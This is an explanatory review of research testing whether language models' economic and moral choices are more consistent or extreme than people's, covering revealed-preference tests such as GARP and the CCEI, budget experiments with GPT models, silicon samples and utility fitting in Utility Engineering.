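# Are the preferences of language models more consistent or more extreme than people's, and can models stand in for people in research?

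## What consistent and extreme preferences are, and why simulation depends on them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of human writing, and then usually train it further to act as an assistant. Since about 2022, economists and psychologists have given these models the same choice tasks they give people, such as dividing a sum of money with a stranger, choosing between a sure payment and a gamble, or judging whether a price rise is fair. Some of these researchers want to know what the models prefer, while others want to learn about people and use the models as a cheap substitute for human participants.

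Steady preferences in a model interest researchers who study the model itself, but they can be a nuisance for those who use it to simulate people. People disagree with one another, and a model with firm preferences of its own may give every simulated person the same answer. Published comparisons often describe models as more consistent or more extreme than people. Each term can refer to several measurements, and a model can be consistent without being extreme, or the reverse.

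### Preferences, rankings and utility

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, and put less trust in what people say about their own tastes. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach in 1938, and a preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. The term fits language models a little loosely, because a shopper who picks the more expensive coffee has to pay for it, while a model only produces text, and in most experiments nothing happens afterwards. Choices are still more useful than self-descriptions in one way, because an experimenter can check them against each other.

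An observer can rank options from an agent's choices if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold over a finite list of options, the agent has a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the agent chooses the option with the higher number. One such function assigns each option the number of options on the list, including itself, that the agent does not prefer to it. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 100, 7, 1.

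Suppose instead that the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No numbers can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Such an agent can also lose money. If it holds A, it will pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but has paid three fees. Economists call this a money pump. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper on testing AI systems against the axioms of decision theory, cites work by Chadwick and colleagues that found that language models' intransitive orderings can be exploited in this way.

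Many experiments on models use a forced choice, a question that offers two options and accepts only one of them as the answer. The experimenter records a preference whether or not the model has one, so these experiments can test transitivity but not completeness.

### Choices from budgets

Unlike a pairwise question, which yields a single comparison, a budget task yields many, because anyone who spends a sum on one bundle of goods passes over every other bundle they could have bought with the same money. If bundle y cost no more than bundle x when the agent bought x, then x is directly revealed preferred to y. The relation also extends through chains, so if x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z.

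The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, the agent never bought y when x would have cost strictly less than the sum spent. Afriat's 1967 theorem states that a set of budget choices passes GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced it. (Concave means, roughly, that a mixture of bundles is at least as good as the bundles themselves.) Andrews is interested in the "if and only if" because it means that once a set of choices passes, no further test of the same choices can show that the agent is irrational in this sense.

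Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on two goods. At prices of 1 and 2, it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2, 4), which costs 2 + 8 = 10. At prices of 2 and 1, it buys (4, 2), which costs 8 + 2 = 10. At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost only 4 + 4 = 8, but the agent bought (2, 4). At the second prices, (2, 4) would also have cost only 8, but the agent bought (4, 2). These choices violate GARP because each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, both times with money to spare. The agent buys more of each good when that good is more expensive. If it had bought (4, 3) at the first prices and (3, 4) at the second, its choices would have satisfied GARP, because each bundle would have cost 11 at the other's prices, which is more than the agent had.

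GARP is a pass-or-fail test. The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, turns it into a score from 0 to 1 by shrinking the budgets on paper until the contradiction goes away. For a factor e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than e times the amount spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices pass. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10. With e at 0.9, the reduced budget is 9, both rejected bundles cost less than that, and the contradiction remains. With e at 0.8, the reduced budget is 8, both rejected bundles cost exactly that, and the choices pass. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. A lower score means that the choices wasted more of the budget. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 outscored human subjects on this index, explains that a score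 of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above everything that was more than 5% cheaper.

Agents with very different tastes can get a perfect score. An agent that spends its whole budget on the first good, whatever the prices, buys (10, 0) on the first occasion above and (5, 0) on the second, and it scores 1. The sensible shopper who buys (4, 3) and (3, 4) also scores 1. Andrews makes the same point about AI systems, where a test could reveal an objective that is coherent but terrible.

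### Noise and decisiveness

People asked the same question twice don't always give the same answer, and neither do language models, which normally pick each word with some randomness. A bare utility function has no room for this. Random utility models make room. In the one named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927, the value of option x on a given occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx², the value of y is a separate draw from its own distribution, and the agent takes whichever comes out higher. The chance that it takes x is

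P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the square root of the variances' sum is 1, and the agent chooses x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances are 0.02 instead, the square root is 0.2, and the probability is Φ(5), about three in ten million short of 100%. The average liking for x and y is the same in both cases, but the second agent is far more decisive, meaning that its choice probability is much further from 50%.

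It is also more consistent. Suppose we add a third option, z, whose mean is 1 below that of y, and ask about each of the three pairs once, with fresh draws each time. About 4% of rounds end in a cycle (such as x over y, y over z, and z over x) when the variances are 0.5, and practically none do when they are 0.02. Less noise makes choices both more extreme and more consistent, so the finding that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, which Andrews credits to Mazeika and colleagues (2025), may partly reflect lower noise.

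The formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise. A gap of 1 with variances of 0.02 gives the same choice frequencies as a gap of 5 with variances of 0.5, so we cannot use those frequencies alone to tell a mild but steady preference from a strong but variable one.

### What "extreme" can mean

Sometimes "extreme" refers to an average. If people's approval of a policy averages 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 and a model's averages 9, the model is more extreme in this sense because its average is closer to the end of the scale.

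"Extreme" can also mean decisive, as when a model gives near-certain answers to a question on which people waver. In research on simulation, the most common complaint is about spread, the amount by which answers differ from one simulated person to the next. If people rate a policy 6 on average, a model that returns 6 for every simulated respondent matches that average exactly but can't show who approves and who objects. Correcting an average that is too extreme doesn't restore missing spread, so a researcher who reads that a model is "more extreme than people" needs to know which quantity the study measured.

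The most common mistake is to compare one model with a group of people. If 100 people answer a question once each and 60 choose A, while one model answers it 100 times and chooses A 98 times, this doesn't show that the model is more consistent, because nobody in the group answered twice. It could be that 60 people would choose A every time and 40 would choose B every time, which would make each person perfectly consistent and more decisive than the model. Or all 100 might waver. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking each person the question repeatedly.

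| Who answers | 100 respondents, once each | One respondent, 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| People with fixed and differing views | 60 choose A | A 100 times, or B 100 times |
| People who all waver | about 60 choose A | A about 60 times |
| One model | not applicable | A 98 times |

The model's 98 should be compared with the answers of one person asked repeatedly, and the crowd's 60 with the answers of a set of simulated people, each given different instructions. If a researcher treats the 100 samples as a population, the estimate is off by 38 percentage points, and the variance of the answers falls from 0.24 to about 0.02.

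*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model, further trained to follow instructions, that was asked to draw one outcome per call from a distribution. It gave the same answer in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, the same model correctly put the shares at 70% and 30%. A model can thus have information about a divided population even when its own repeated answers show no division, and whether the division appears depends on how the researcher asks.

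### Homo silicus

Two early proposals shaped how researchers use models in place of people, and they made different assumptions about the model's preferences. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, started from economic theory. Theorists have long given an imaginary person, *homo economicus*, preferences, money and information, then deduced how that person would behave. Horton proposed a language model counterpart, *homo silicus*. Researchers would give the model these attributes in the prompt, place it in a scenario, and observe what it chooses.

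Horton's main example came from dictator games, in which one player decides how much money each of two players receives. In one choice, the decider could take 600 and give the other player 400, or take 300 and give the other player 700. Horton told GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, that it cared only about equality, only about the total, or only about its own payoff. The most capable version chose accordingly, while weaker versions typically picked the same option whatever the instruction. With no instruction, the most capable version chose the largest total.

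Three further experiments followed published studies. In the first, GPT-3 judged a shop that raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, and it objected less when the prompt gave it right-wing views. In the second, it favoured whichever division of a safety budget the prompt presented as the status quo, as people do. In the third, it played an employer, and a minimum wage shifted its choices towards more experienced applicants. All the experiments together cost about $50.

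Horton used prompts to give GPT-3 preferences rather than assuming it already had human ones. He noted that people's choices were divided in nearly all of the dictator games, while GPT-3's showed no such natural variation until the prompts supplied it. He argued that one model can provide more than a single observation because it has no fixed persona, so a researcher can make many agents out of it. This approach assumed that the model's own preferences are weak enough for an instruction to replace them, and that its training text contains enough human reasoning about prices, wages and bargains for it to follow the instruction as a person would.

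GPT-3 could have been repeating memorised results, since the original studies are probably in its training text. Horton asked it what fractions of people had chosen "left" in four of the dictator games. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the true figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. GPT-3 therefore could not recite the results, at least when asked in this way.

The 200 identical answers described above are hard to reconcile with another of Horton's arguments, at least for a model trained to follow instructions. In reply to the charge that a model merely averages its training text, he argued that models are more like random number generators than estimators. He said that a model trained on many people's random draws between 0 and 1 would return any number in that range about equally often, rather than repeatedly answering 0.5.

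A later version of the paper reran the dictator games on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, 100 times per game and persona. Without personas, the models' choices were still quite unlike people's and varied from model to model. With personas, the models followed instructions almost perfectly, which made their choices very lopsided. GPT-4o agents told to care about the total payoff always chose "left" in one game and never did in the other five, while the share of people choosing "left" ranged from 27% to 100% across the games.

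The later version mixed the types to recover the human shares. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% total-maximisers, 10% equality-seekers and 53% egoists. In a set of two-stage games, such mixtures roughly halved the mean squared error across the models, from 0.182 without personas to 0.094. However, the spread in such a sample comes from the mixture weights, which came from human data.

Horton wanted to use simulations only as cheap pilots for experiments that researchers would later run on people. He pointed out that much of social science cares more about the direction of an effect than its exact size. A simulation can get the direction right even if its answers vary far less than people's.

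### Silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues wanted to reproduce the spread of people's answers. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real respondents to American surveys, with facts such as race, age, sex, ideology and party. GPT-3 then answered as that respondent. They called the resulting set of simulated subjects, one for each human subject, a silicon sample.

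The overall share of a vote V is the sum, over all backstories B, of P(V given B) × P(B). The people whose writing trained GPT-3 are not a fair sample of Americans, so the model's implicit P(B) is wrong. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the P(B) of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and relied on the model only for P(V given B). The method therefore works only if the model's P(V given B) is accurate. They assumed that GPT-3 contains many distributions of answers, and that a suitable backstory selects the one belonging to a real group. They called the degree to which this holds "algorithmic fidelity". If a model showed the same firm preference under every backstory, P(V given B) would be the same for all B, and changing P(B) would not change the predicted vote share.

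The assumption held up fairly well for presidential votes. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker had voted for, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Agreement, all respondents | Agreement, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
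| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have covered the election in the last row. For strong partisans, simulated and reported votes agreed 97% of the time in all three years. The simulation clearly failed only for independents, whose simulated and reported votes had a correlation of just 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues observed that political scientists also find this group the hardest to predict. Backstories are least informative about independents, and any political lean in the model would plausibly affect their simulated votes the most.

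Two other tests covered more than votes. In one, GPT-3 and people listed four words to describe each party's supporters, and 2,873 judges tried to tell the lists apart. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. In the other, GPT-3 predicted a respondent's answer to one survey question from their answers to eleven others. The strength of association between questions was close to that in the real data, on average 0.026 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

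The agreement figures cannot show whether GPT-3 was as unsure as the people it stood for, because the researchers cut its probabilities at 50% to compare them with recorded votes. A simulated voter with a 51% chance of voting for Trump and another with a 99% chance both counted as Trump voters. Argyle and colleagues expected the distributions of simulated and human answers to match given enough subjects, but they did not claim that a silicon subject reproduces the particular person behind it.

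Simulation of this sort needs a model that stays coherent within a persona and changes between personas. A single consistency score can't measure both. Andrews, who writes about testing models rather than simulating people, proposes a compatible rule of fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within it, because there is no clear reason why answers given in different roles should agree.

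How well the backstory works varies considerably from question to question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study by C. Wang of the European Social Survey, in which simulated and observed country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 when the prompt left out the country and 0.52 when it included it. Newer models have not closed the gap. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of drawing silicon samples from GPT 5.4. The much cheaper method did at least as well as the other, but both still departed meaningfully from the human samples.

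## Budget experiments that compare models with people

In a budget experiment, each person makes many choices and gets their own consistency score, so researchers can compare a model with individual people rather than with the pooled answers of a crowd. In 2023, Chen and colleagues published such a comparison in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Several later studies build on it. Models have changed so much since then that the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the difficulties in interpreting them remain.

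### The 2023 experiment

Each task asked the respondent to divide 100 points between two goods and stated how much a point put into each would return. For example, a point might return 0.8 dollars if put into asset A or 0.2 dollars if put into asset B. Chen and colleagues drew these rates at random between 0.1 and 1. Each set of 25 tasks produced one CCEI, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the choices fit a single utility function.

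The tasks covered four domains, each with two goods. The risk tasks used two assets with equal chances of being the one that paid out. The time tasks used money today and money a month later, the social preference tasks used money for oneself and money for an anonymous stranger, and the food tasks used ham and tomatoes.

The researchers instructed GPT to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. It completed each domain 100 times, making 10,000 choices in all. The human participants were 347 Americans from a representative online sample, who received $6 each and had a 1 in 30 chance of a bonus. Outside the food domain, the bonus depended on one of their choices. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three versions of the tasks, so the main comparison involves only a little over 110 people.

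| Domain | GPT, standard version | People, standard version | GPT, prices restated | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The average CCEIs in the first two columns look almost the same, but GPT passed GARP, the underlying test of whether all choices fit a single utility function, more often than people did. GPT passed in 95, 89, 81 and 92 of its 100 runs, in the order of the table, while the published figures imply that about 61%, 79%, 52% and 43% of people passed. The size of GPT's lead also depends on which people it is compared with, since average CCEIs in earlier human studies ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918.

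High scores would be meaningless if the test were easy, so Chen and colleagues simulated respondents who divided their points at random. Of these, 99.9% violated GARP, and their average CCEI was about 0.72. An agent that always buys only one good gets a perfect score, so they also checked whether GPT was ignoring prices. They calculated the correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative quantity bought, which is −1 for someone who always buys relatively less of a good as it becomes relatively more expensive. GPT's averages were between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. In the standard version, GPT-3.5's choices were therefore more regular than the average participant's.

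### What GPT-3.5 seemed to prefer

The researchers then estimated which utility function fitted the choices best. For the social and food domains they used

U(x₁, x₂) = [αx₁^ρ + (1 − α)x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods. The weight α shows how much the first good counts, and ρ shows how readily the agent gives up one good for the other. At ρ = 1 it puts everything on whichever good offers the better weighted return, and at lower values it evens out the amounts. The risk and time domains used a closely related function with the same two parameters.

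| Domain, and what α weights | α, GPT | α, people | ρ, GPT | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: the better payoff | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time: money today | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social: one's own money | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food: meat | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

People gave their own money nearly three times the weight of a stranger's, while GPT weighted the two almost equally. GPT was more consistent than people but not more extreme on average, as its weights were nearer the middle in every domain. Its weights also varied far less across runs than people's did across individuals. The standard deviation of the weight on one's own money was 0.019 for GPT and 0.203 for people, and that of the weight on meat was 0.005 for GPT and 0.236 for people.

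All eight parameter estimates for GPT are close to 0.5. An agent with both parameters at 0.5 simply divides its points in proportion to the two rates of return. If a point brings 0.8 units of one good or 0.2 of the other, the agent puts 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. In sample answers that Chen and colleagues print for these same rates, GPT put 75 points on money today, 80 on money for itself and 70 on meat.

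GPT may therefore have applied one numerical rule in all four domains rather than having four sets of preferences. This is an inference from the estimates, and the experiment did not test it. A model that followed such a rule would score a CCEI of 1 in every domain, even if it did not distinguish one domain from another.

### The same budgets in other words

In a second version of the tasks, Chen and colleagues stated prices in points per dollar instead of dollars per point, so respondents read that 1.25 points return 1 dollar rather than that 1 point returns 0.8 dollars. The affordable bundles were the same, so a respondent with settled preferences should have chosen as before. Averaged over the four domains, GPT's score fell by 0.154 and people's by 0.027. In the social domain, GPT's score fell to 0.698, slightly below the average for random choosers.

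A third version replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options from the budget line. GPT's average fell by 0.147, while people's fell by 0.009. More than half of GPT's runs in the risk and food domains now scored below 0.9.

Chen and colleagues speculate that GPT relies on stock phrases when a task looks unfamiliar. "50-50 split" is common in texts about dividing things, so GPT may tend toward the midpoint when the prices take the less usual form. They also speculate that "all or nothing" leads GPT to pick the first or last option in a list.

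Splitting the points 50-50 can't be the whole explanation. Someone who did this every time would pass GARP, because spending half the budget on each good maximizes a well-known utility function (α = 0.5, ρ = 0). The correlation between relative price and relative quantity would be −1. GPT's correlations under restated prices were −0.053 for risk, −0.116 for time, 0.267 for social and −0.499 for food. To produce correlations near zero, GPT must often have put more points on the good with the worse rate. In one printed answer, when 1.25 points bought a dollar today and 5 points bought a dollar next month, GPT put 40 points on today and 60 on next month. It had put 75 on today when the same prices came in the standard form.

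GPT had passed the comprehension questions for the restated version, which included converting 90 points into 72 dollars. It could do this arithmetic when asked, but its allocations did not reliably reflect it.

### Personas and randomness

Chen and colleagues also told GPT to decide as a woman or a man, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary or a college education, or an Asian or an African American person. These personas did not significantly change its consistency or its estimated preferences. The estimated weight on its own money was 0.510 when GPT decided as a young child, 0.514 as an elderly person, and 0.512 with no persona.

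The human participants did differ by group. Those from ethnic minorities had CCEIs about 0.03 lower than white participants, and those with at most a high-school education put about 0.10 more weight on meat than the middle education group. Chen and colleagues find GPT's insensitivity to personas somewhat reassuring, because it means the quality of its decisions doesn't depend on the kind of person it is told to be. But this insensitivity is a defect for simulation, because a silicon sample built from these prompts would show no difference between children and pensioners, and a researcher might report that age has no effect.

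Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't produce as much variety as there is among people either. Average CCEIs stayed about the same. In the risk domain, the standard deviation of ρ across runs rose from 0.07 to 0.13 at a temperature of 0.5, and was 0.11 at a temperature of 1. Among people it was 4.38, although a few extreme estimates probably account for much of that.

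### A hundred runs of one subject

Chen and colleagues also checked the difficulty of the test in an appendix, though the results are more informative about uniformity. They built 10,000 artificial respondents by drawing 25 choices at random from all of GPT's choices in a domain, so each respondent combined choices from many runs. They did the same with the human choices. The table compares the failure rates of these artificial respondents with those of the original respondents.

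| Domain | GPT's own runs failing GARP | GPT patchworks failing | People failing GARP | Human patchworks failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 7.9% | 39% | 95.4% |
| Time | 11% | 26.3% | 21% | 96.6% |
| Social | 19% | 26.0% | 48% | 99.8% |
| Food | 8% | 8.5% | 57% | 99.8% |

Mixing the choices of different people almost always produced contradictions, even though many of those people were perfectly consistent on their own. For example, one person may prefer ham and another tomatoes. Mixing the choices from different GPT runs reduced consistency only slightly in the risk and food domains, and only moderately in the other two. As Chen and colleagues note, mixing produces few contradictions when respondents share the same preferences.

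The patchworks are also evidence that GPT's high scores didn't depend on copying its earlier answers, which it could see because the 25 tasks came in one uninterrupted series. Each patchwork combines answers from separate runs that had no access to one another, and in the risk domain 92% of patchworks still passed.

A hundred copies of an inconsistent chooser would all fail GARP, so uniformity alone does not produce a pass. But when every run follows the same rule and that rule satisfies GARP, nearly all the runs will pass, and later passes add little evidence to the first. GPT's 95 passes out of 100 in the risk domain are therefore closer to one consistent subject than to 95. One such subject would not have stood out among the participants, since more than half of them also passed in three of the four domains.

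More runs therefore measure the model more precisely but don't make it a better sample of people. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to treat each fresh prompt as an independent observation and calculate sample sizes as they would for human subjects. By that method, 24 runs are enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in the average CCEI for risk. This calculation is valid when the question is about a particular model, but not when it is about a population.

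### Larger and smaller models

Wang and colleagues also repeated the risk and social tasks on four newer models, with 100 runs per condition. Two of them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were large for their time. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are small enough to run on a single good graphics card. In the standard version, each model answered one task at a time. In one variation it chose from 21 listed options, and in another it received all 25 tasks in one prompt.

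| Model | Domain | Standard | 21 options | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.739 |
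| Qwen2.5 7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.889 |

The two large models did not have GPT-3.5's trouble with lists of options, but the small ones did. Llama was less consistent than people in the risk domain even in the standard version, so language models are not always more consistent than people. Restating the prices had pushed GPT-3.5 below random choice in the social domain. Wang and colleagues did not test that change, so their results do not show whether the large models share this weakness. All four models are well behind those now in use. The large ones already scored at or near 1.000, so this version of the test can measure almost no further improvement.

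Wang and colleagues also gave models personas, based on demographic traits and occupations, and none of their 112 comparisons showed a significant change in the CCEI. The same personas changed the models' choices in one-shot games about sharing and risk in about 36% of comparisons. Because the CCEI doesn't depend on tastes, an unchanged score isn't evidence that a persona prompt failed.

According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that GARP compliance dropped substantially when models were given specialist roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist". This is hard to reconcile with what Wang and colleagues found when they assigned occupations, and the difference could come from the models, the wording of the roles or the tasks. Until someone runs both sets of prompts on the same model, researchers who use expert personas should check consistency within each role.

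### Attitudes to risk

A respondent can have a high CCEI and still make a basic mistake in the risk domain. Because the two assets are equally likely to pay, getting 60 dollars if A pays and 20 if B pays is the same gamble as getting 20 if A pays and 60 if B pays. A respondent who buys more of the more expensive asset could therefore have had the same gamble for fewer points. Someone who always puts every point on asset A makes this mistake whenever B has the better rate, but still passes GARP.

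Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, therefore applied a stricter test to GPT-4. They measured how far its choices departed from expected utility theory, in which an agent values a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They compared GPT-4 with people using data from an earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues (2014). GPT-4 had an average CCEI of 0.998 and was also significantly closer to expected utility than people were, so its consistency was not limited to the weaker test.

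The fitted preferences were less clear-cut. Kim and colleagues allowed for disappointment aversion, in which an agent gives the worse of two equally likely payoffs more than half the weight. At the average estimates, people gave the worse payoff about 56% of the weight and GPT-4 gave it about 47%, so they conclude that GPT leans towards the better outcome and people towards the worse. But in the 2023 experiment people leaned towards the better outcome, with a weight of 0.618, and did so more strongly than GPT-3.5. The two studies used different models and estimation methods, so they are not directly comparable. Even so, GPT leaned towards the better outcome more than people did in one study and less in the other, mainly because the two groups of people differed. Neither result supports a general statement about how models and people weigh better and worse outcomes.

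On the scale of risk aversion that Kim and colleagues used, where higher numbers mean more caution, GPT-4 averaged 0.590 and people averaged 3.259. A few extremely cautious people produced most of that gap. Three-quarters of people scored below 0.947, while the most cautious 5% scored above 23. GPT-4 was close to the median person. A simulation based on it might describe typical investors quite well but miss those who avoid nearly all risk, which would matter a lot in a study of who buys insurance, for example.

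Kim and colleagues also tried to change the model's preferences with data. They showed GPT-4 the past choices of simulated customers, whose true preferences they knew, and asked it to recommend investments. After one past choice, its recommendations were unrelated to the customer's risk aversion. With ten or more, the two were related, and the relation strengthened up to the maximum of 175 choices, although it remained imperfect. The recommendations barely reflected the customer's disappointment aversion at any sample size. When the customers were real people, the recommendations were somewhat less consistent, with an average CCEI of 0.970. For one customer who had repeatedly bought more of the more expensive asset, GPT-4 recommended the same mistake, which is poor advice but is what a simulation of that customer should do.

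### More than two goods

Andrews accepts that the 2023 experiment was powerful enough for its purpose, but argues that GARP may be a more demanding test with more than two goods and a larger number of budgets. Experimenters have kept the tasks small because people get tired, but a model can answer thousands of questions about many goods at little cost.

There is also a mathematical reason to use more than two goods. Chen and colleagues cite a 1958 result by Rose showing that, with two goods, checking direct comparisons is as good as checking whole chains of them, because if a chain of choices leads back to its start, some pair of choices contradict each other. With three or more goods, choices can form a cycle that a money pump exploits even when no two of them conflict.

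*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) goes some way towards the richer setting, since its test of moral opinions has five dimensions. Seror asked 39 models how much they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 5, with five statements. These concerned withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings, letting machines make moral decisions, using personal data without consent for the benefit of society, risking harm to a few people to save many, and restricting individual freedom for the general welfare. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose one of 100 combinations of answers. A budget-like constraint limited the combinations, so moving closer to its preferred answer on one question could take the model further from its preferred answer on another.

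The lists were random and might leave out a model's preferred combination, so even a model with stable views could violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models, including at least one from each provider, were more consistent than 95% of the random datasets. Seror takes this as a sign that approximately stable moral preferences are not confined to one company's models.

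About two models would have passed by chance, so seven is more than chance would explain. But the other 32 could not be distinguished from random choosers at that level, whereas scores on two-good budgets were nearly perfect. The extra dimensions or the long lists of options may have made the test harder, as lists of only 11 had already lowered GPT-3.5's scores. Seror compared the models with random choice rather than with people, so the results don't show whether people would have done any better.

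For the seven models that passed, the estimated ideal answers ran from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. Like GPT-3.5 in the experiment with ham and tomatoes, these models were fairly consistent and not extreme. Seror warns that the estimates assume the models are fully consistent, which is only approximately true, and so also sorted the seven with a method that doesn't need this assumption. The method mixed the models' choices and looked for groups whose combined choices satisfied GARP. Each pair of models ended up in the same group in only 24% to 48% of 500 attempts. Different models may therefore disagree in ways that repeated runs of one model do not, but the test gives no evidence that their disagreements resemble those between people.

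## Fitting a utility function to choices between outcomes

Budget tasks cover only a few goods at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences are consistent across a much wider range, from household objects to world events. The paper, written mostly by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. The researchers had models choose between pairs of written outcomes, fitted a utility function to each model's answers, and checked how well it predicted answers left out of the fit.

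### From single answers to utilities

The researchers compiled 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and asked it to reply with the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. The model answered each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other. If it chose the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for the kayak.

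Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders because models often favour one answer letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked A whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum fell to $1,000. The researchers conclude that a model expresses indifference by picking the same letter every time, and that averaging the two orders correctly records this as 50%. They also show that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports their conclusion. However, a mild preference for the car would also average out to 50% if the habit of answering A were strong enough to hide it, so the method may miss weak preferences.

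The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each, so the researchers used 8,965 of them, about 7%. They began with random pairs and fitted a first set of utilities. Then they asked about a batch of 500 pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and fitted the utilities again. Comparing outcomes with similar utilities gives more information about the ranking than comparing outcomes that are far apart.

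The researchers fitted Thurstone's random utility model, which assigns each outcome a mean and a variance. They adjusted these 1,000 numbers until the predicted choice probabilities were as close as possible to the observed ones. They then tested the fitted model on random pairs of outcomes that had not been used in the fit. A prediction counted as correct if it named the outcome that the language model had chosen more often. Frequent preference cycles would lower the share of correct predictions.

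### How regular the answers were

The main experiment covered 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Mazeika and colleagues compared them with a simulated respondent that answered A or B at random. GPT-4o, then one of the most capable models, did far better than this baseline.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
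| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

Average confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option. The random answerer scores 58.7% instead of 50% because 20 random answers rarely split ten to ten. GPT-4o's confidence is therefore about 32 percentage points above chance, rather than the 40 points a 50% baseline would suggest.

Mazeika and colleagues write that cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. The 2.5% in the table is calculated from the logarithm they print for GPT-4o, so either they don't count GPT-4o among the largest models or the two figures disagree. Both rates are much lower than random answers would produce. Confidence also rose with capability, so some of the decline in cycles may come from lower noise, as in the Thurstone example.

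Accuracy on held-out pairs also rose with capability. Across models, it had a correlation of 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers describe this as a trend with scale, although they compared accuracy with test scores, not model size. Part of the trend may come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Both tasks require the model to read options and reply with a letter, and a weak model that can't do this reliably will score badly on both, whatever it prefers.

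The 92% was also easier to reach than it may seem, because the test pairs were random. The researchers chose close pairs to fit the utility function, but a random pair may well compare an asteroid impact with a kayak. The result shows that GPT-4o ranks very different outcomes in a stable order. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is consistent in close decisions, where consistency is harder.

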